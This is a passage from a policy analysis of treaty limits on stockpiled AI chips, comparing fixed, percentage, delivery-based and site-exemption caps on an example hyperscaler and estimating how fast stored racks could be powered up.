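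- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose production limits, a global registry and records of who has held each chip.
- *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft treaty written with Andrea Miotti, would require countries to report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. A full warehouse would presumably qualify.
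- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that large computing providers report where their AI data centers are. That alone would miss a separate warehouse.
- *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify stockpiles of AI chips at home and abroad.

Any limit would depend heavily on such records, because stored chips are hard to detect from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. The same computing power fits in 56 GB300 racks, which need no cooling while stored in a warehouse.

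Ownership records are incomplete too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. The untraced 22% is more than a 12.5% ceiling would allow in storage, although a treaty's reporting rules should identify many of these chips' owners.

### Four designs tested on the same company

A treaty would bind countries, but each government would probably have to divide its allowance among companies. The example company here has 2.6 million GB300 GPUs, which matches the average computing power of the five largest hyperscalers. The number it has received doubles every ten months. Its chips ordinarily wait one month to be installed, so about 174,000 of them (7%) are in storage.

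The tests use three cases:

- **Ordinary growth:** the wait stays at one month and no site is late.
- **Late site:** a one-gigawatt site opens six months late and adds 360,000 GPUs at the peak, for a total of 534,000 (21%).
- **Early receipt:** the company starts taking ownership of about $3 billion of racks a month before their sites are ready, as Amazon did. If that is 60,000 GPUs a month and each waits three months longer in the company's ownership, it adds 180,000, for a total of 354,000.

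The extra three months is an assumption, since Amazon has not disclosed how long its racks wait.

| Design | Limit for this company | Ordinary growth | Late site | Early receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 325,000 GPUs | Breach after nine months | Breach | Breach |
| Percentage of the fleet | 12.5% | Within the limit | Breach | Slight breach (12.7%) |
| Months of deliveries | Number received in the last three months (488,000) | Within the limit | Breach | Within the limit |
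| Exemptions for named sites | 5% of the fleet (130,000), excluding chips assigned to a site for up to six months | Within the limit | Within the limit if six months late, breach if a year late | Depends on whether the racks have named sites |

#### A fixed number

The limit of 325,000 is 12.5% of the company's GPUs at the start. Growth alone takes the stock from 174,000 to 325,000 in nine months, so the limit fails even if nothing goes wrong. Doubling it would add only ten months. A fixed limit would be practical only after growth had slowed, or if negotiators revised it every few months.

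US export policy offers an example of a fixed limit, though on sales rather than storage. In March 2026 US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 Nvidia H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). AMD's similar MI325 would count toward the same limit, so a company couldn't exceed it by buying from both suppliers. But a group with four subsidiaries might claim 300,000 chips unless the rule treated them as one buyer.

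A company could also replace its stored chips with better ones. At the recent rate of improvement, a reserve with a constant number of chips could gain about 60% in computing power each year. Setting the limit in H100-equivalents would prevent this, but a growing company would then reach its limit even sooner.

#### A percentage of the fleet

A percentage limit rises with the fleet, so with ordinary growth and a one-month wait, stored chips never exceed it. But if the fleet doubles every ten months, a wait of about two months, which is within the normal range, is enough to pass 12.5%.

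The same ceiling is very lenient on an owner that isn't growing. If its chips last five years and it buys new ones only to replace old ones, each could spend seven and a half months in storage before the stored share reached 12.5%. Such an owner would therefore have the most freedom to build a reserve, even though it has the least reason to store chips.

Small owners would have trouble staying under a 12.5% limit when a site ran late. CoreWeave may have passed 12.5% during the Denton delay, and Tesla would have if it had stored the H100s that went to X. A national limit would allow more delays. If US chips ordinarily waited one month, two one-gigawatt sites could be late at the same time and the country would stay under 12.5%. A third would put it over, and one pause on grid connections could delay several sites.

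An owner could lower its stored percentage by keeping old chips on its books, especially if the treaty counted chips instead of computing power. An owner with 875,000 installed H100s and 125,000 stored GB300 GPUs would have 12.5% of its chips in storage, but 26% of its computing power.

Another US export rule limits H200 sales to China to a percentage of US sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* estimates that the rule would cap sales to China at around 1 million chips, half of the roughly 2 million Nvidia had sold in the United States. Nvidia could raise such a cap by selling more chips at home. A percentage limit on storage has a similar weakness, because an owner can raise its allowance by acquiring more chips.

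#### A number of months of deliveries

Here the company may store no more chips than it received in the previous three months. If every chip waits the same time, this limit allows a wait of up to three months however fast the company grows, which makes it fairer to growing companies than a percentage limit. It also leaves the example company room to receive chips early, and the late site exceeds the limit by only 46,000 GPUs.

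The limit works badly when deliveries stop. Suppose the late site is a GPU cloud company's only site. At the end of June, the company has 360,000 GPUs in storage and a limit of 180,000. By the end of September, it has 240,000 left to install, but its limit has fallen to zero because nothing has arrived for three months. Stopping deliveries was a sensible response to the backlog, but the company's excess over the limit grew from 180,000 GPUs to 240,000 as a result.

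A company that wanted a larger reserve could buy more chips, since the limit would let it store everything it received in the last three months. Two subsidiaries could also sell the same racks back and forth and report each sale as a delivery, so the rule should count each chip as delivered only once.

#### Exemptions for chips assigned to a site

The last design sets a low limit of 130,000 on chips not assigned to a particular site and exempts assigned chips for up to six months after delivery. It handles the late site best. When power arrives six months late, each GPU waits seven months, so one batch of 60,000 at a time counts toward the limit for about a month, which keeps the company within it. If the site were a year late, 180,000 GPUs would have lost their exemptions by the end of September, and the company would be in breach.

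Chips received early are harder to fit under the limit, because companies use warehouses partly to delay deciding where each rack will go. If the 180,000 early GPUs had no assigned sites, they would put the company over its limit. It would have to choose a site for each rack, even if it later changed its mind.

An owner could assign chips to a site it never expected to open, or move them to a new site on paper each time an exemption ran out. To prevent this, the six months should run from the chip's first delivery, even if the chip is later assigned to another site. A site should also have no more exempt chips than it could power.

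Inspectors would have to judge whether the site's opening date was realistic. That could be difficult, because first-time developers are building almost half of planned US data center capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures cited by Bryant. A signed grid agreement and a finished building would be better evidence than a developer's announcement.

This design fits the three cases best but needs the most paperwork and inspection. A limit based on deliveries would be simpler, but it would need an exception for owners that had stopped buying.

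#### Ways around all four

A company could meet any of these limits by leaving racks with suppliers. If the example company reversed its early-receipt policy, its total would fall by 180,000 GPUs without any of them being moved. Counting assemblers' finished racks would close this gap, but suppliers would then need an allowance too.

A company could get around a limit on stored chips by bolting racks into a hall without power and calling them installed, or by running new chips for a day and returning them to the warehouse. Inspectors would therefore need to check the hall's power supply, and the rules would have to cover chips the owner had removed as well as those it had never used.

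### How quickly stored chips could start running

The case for a lenient limit is that chips without power can't train or run an AI model. An owner planning to violate a treaty could more easily misuse chips that are already running. If 7% of a country's chips are in storage, the other 93% are available immediately, subject to whatever monitoring the treaty imposes.

The argument for a strict limit is that an owner might not have to wait for the intended data center. It could put stored racks in halls that already have power, including by removing older chips, as BloombergNEF suggests. It could also connect temporary generators to a finished building. The table gives rough estimates for the 360,000 GPUs in the late-site case.

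| Route | First racks running | All 360,000 GPUs running | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered halls with liquid cooling | 2–4 weeks | 2–6 months | Space and installation crews |
| Older halls with air cooling | 4–6 months | 8–12 months | New cooling and wiring |
| Finished buildings with temporary generators | 1–3 months | A year or more | Generators, fuel and permits |

The first row relies on CoreWeave's experience of bringing servers online within weeks. Installing 360,000 GPUs would take six months at CoreWeave's best reported daily rate in Denton, or about two months at Amazon's company-wide rate if Amazon installed nothing else.

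Most older halls would need liquid cooling first. RDP's 16-week estimate for a typical deployment is a reasonable minimum for converting one. Large halls would probably take longer, particularly if the owner needed new electrical equipment.

Replacing old chips with the stored ones would also add only part of the stored chips' computing power. The 360,000 stored GPUs have about as much computing power as 900,000 H100s, but powering them would mean switching off about 550,000 H100s. The net gain would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of the stored chips' computing power.

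After the swap, the 550,000 old chips might go into the same warehouses. If a treaty counted only chips that had never been installed, the owner's counted stock would fall to zero while the number of chips in its warehouses rose. The rule on surplus chips in the draft by Scher and colleagues would prevent this.

Temporary generation is practical for a small site but difficult for a large one. If each generator supplied 2.5 megawatts, 360,000 GPUs would need about 400 generators, plus spares and a large supply of fuel. Bryant reports that Caterpillar and Bloom Energy are already accumulating orders for on-site power. An ordinary company would have to wait behind those orders, but a government in a hurry could take generators from other users and waive permits.

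Whether the first few racks matter depends on what the treaty prohibits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 calculations, the amount of training they would ban, in 1.2 days. That much computing power requires 56 GB300 racks and about 11 megawatts, which five of the generators could supply. A violator could therefore finish a prohibited run long before it had installed the rest of its stock.

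Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey set the ban at 10^27 calculations. The same 56 racks would take more than three years to reach that threshold, and all 360,000 GPUs would take about 13 days. A limit on the size of the reserve is much more useful under this higher threshold. Under the lower one, any practical limit would leave enough chips for a violation, so knowing where every rack is would matter more than limiting how many there are.

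Satellite images might show hundreds of generators or new chillers, but not workers exchanging racks inside a working data center. If inspectors sealed warehouses and checked them often, a country could still break the seals openly, but it would have trouble taking the chips unnoticed. With those checks in place, there is a good case for setting the limit on stored chips high enough to cover ordinary delays.

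### Whether 2024–2026 is a fair baseline

The waiting times and shares of chips in storage used in these tests come from a period of exceptional growth. A treaty that also capped chip production would leave fewer new chips waiting for buildings, so limits based on 2024–2026 could be far too loose.

The production cap in the MIRI draft is meant to allow companies to replace aging chips and expand modestly. If the example company only replaced its chips every five years, it would receive about 43,000 GPUs a month instead of 174,000. A three-month wait would put 130,000 in storage, or 5% of the total. A 12.5% limit would allow 325,000, so the company could hold 195,000 GPUs in reserve that it didn't need for normal operations.

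A treaty would have to begin with the chips already in storage. If the company's chips had been waiting three months, it would start with 488,000 uninstalled GPUs. If it could keep installing 141,000 a month, the rate before the cap, while 43,000 new ones arrived each month, it would need almost four months to get down to 130,000. Chips for a late site would take longer because they would still be waiting for power.

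A production cap could also slow the completion of the data centers needed to install the stored chips. Developers might abandon unfinished data centers if they expected fewer chips in the future, leaving no place to install some of the stored racks.

The stock could even grow between the treaty's signing and its entry into force. For New START, signed in April 2010, that gap was about ten months. A similar gap would give a buyer who ordered extra chips on the day of signing time to receive many of them before the limits applied. Chinese buyers had a similar incentive to stockpile before each round of export controls.

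Bringing existing chips under monitoring could also add to the backlog. Scher and colleagues propose moving small clusters into larger declared facilities, and acknowledge that this might require new data center capacity. Owners would have to store any chips removed before that capacity was ready.

A temporary allowance that shrank on a fixed schedule would cover the initial stock without setting a permanent limit at boom-time levels. For the example company, the allowance could start at 20% of the fleet and fall to 5% over a year or so, with exemptions for chips whose sites were delayed. The seven years that New START allowed would be much too long, because most chips initially in storage would be near or past the end of their useful lives before the final limit applied.
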